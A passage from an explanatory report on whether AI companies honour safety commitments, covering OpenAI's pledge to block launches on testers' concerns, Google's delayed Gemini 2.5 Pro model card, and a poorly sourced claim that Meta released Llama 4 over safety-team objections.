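- sometimes let volunteers try a model early and comment on it;
- announce even small updates, and list their known limitations.

OpenAI's promise to block launches based on testers' impressions goes further than most company rules, because it covers the kind of evidence that is easiest to dismiss. A reviewer who thinks a model feels wrong can now point to a public commitment. However, OpenAI did not say who decides when an impression is serious enough to block a launch, or what happens if executives disagree.

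OpenAI's later record is mixed. Its cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is consistent with the promise, though the company is not known to have cited that promise. But earlier in 2026 it had released GPT-5.6 despite disclosing a decline in the model's behaviour, so OpenAI can evidently still launch a model despite a "blocking" concern.

### Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

In late March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called its most capable model yet, without publishing a model card (its name for what OpenAI and Anthropic call a system card). Critics said this broke Google's July 2023 promise at the White House to publish a safety report with every major release more powerful than existing models. Google had made similar promises under a G7 code of conduct in October 2023 and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024.

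According to Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, a Google spokesperson said that the model had undergone "pre-release testing", including development and assurance evaluations, and that a report was "forthcoming". By this account, the report was missing because it was unfinished, not because Google had skipped the tests or disliked the results. Google first gave this answer on 2 April, and a week later it had still not published a model card.

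A six-page model card appeared about three weeks after the release, and one expert on AI governance called it "meager" and "worrisome". A longer report followed in late June. That August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was meeting the commitments and that its models, including Gemini 2.5, undergo rigorous checks by the UK AI Security Institute and other outside testers (Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). In April, Google had not answered when Fortune asked whether the British or American government institutes had evaluated the model.

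Google says it tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before the release, and no public evidence contradicts this. Nobody has reported that its reviewers objected or ran out of time. The late disclosure is well documented, but it is very weak evidence that a review was skipped or overruled. The late report might reflect a general haste that also affected the tests, though this is speculation.

Because of the delay, the public could use the model for about three weeks while outside experts could not see what Google had tested or point out what it had missed. Google had called the first version a "preview", much as it had called Bard an experiment, and said in May that the detailed report would come with the final version. The lawmakers asked Google to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, and to publish exact dates for its tests. Those dates would be the simplest way to establish whether the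 testing really came before release.

Like Google, OpenAI had gaps in its reporting. It published the system card for its Deep Research tool weeks after launch and issued no safety report for GPT-4.1, saying the model was "not a frontier model". Critics found Meta's report on Llama 4 too short and vague.

### The untraced claim about Llama 4

A much more serious accusation concerns Llama 4, a family of open-weight models that Meta released in April 2025. According to Intelligibberish's *Meta Pushed Llama 4 Out the Door Over Safety Team Objections*, Meta's safety researchers found that the company had not tested the models enough and that some results on dangerous abilities were concerning. They recommended a delay, but Meta's leaders released the models anyway.

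If this is true, it is the clearest override described here, with a finding, a recommendation to wait and a decision to launch regardless. It would also be the most consequential, because Meta could not recall the weights. But the article is unsigned. It cites "internal documents surfaced by Futurism" without linking to them or giving their titles, dates or authors, and it quotes the phrase "over their explicit objections" without identifying who wrote or said it.

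No first-hand source for the claim has been found, in Futurism or elsewhere, but it could still be true. Futurism may have published such a story, and the claim is plausible because Meta was competing hard and its published safety report was thin. The thin report doesn't corroborate the claim, though, since Meta may simply have disclosed little.

The accusation about Bard is much better sourced, because two newspapers reported it separately and the accused manager replied in detail. The article on Llama 4 says only that Meta has not responded in detail to the allegations. Until someone produces the documents, or a journalist describes having seen them, the Llama 4 claim should not count as a known case of Meta overruling its safety team.
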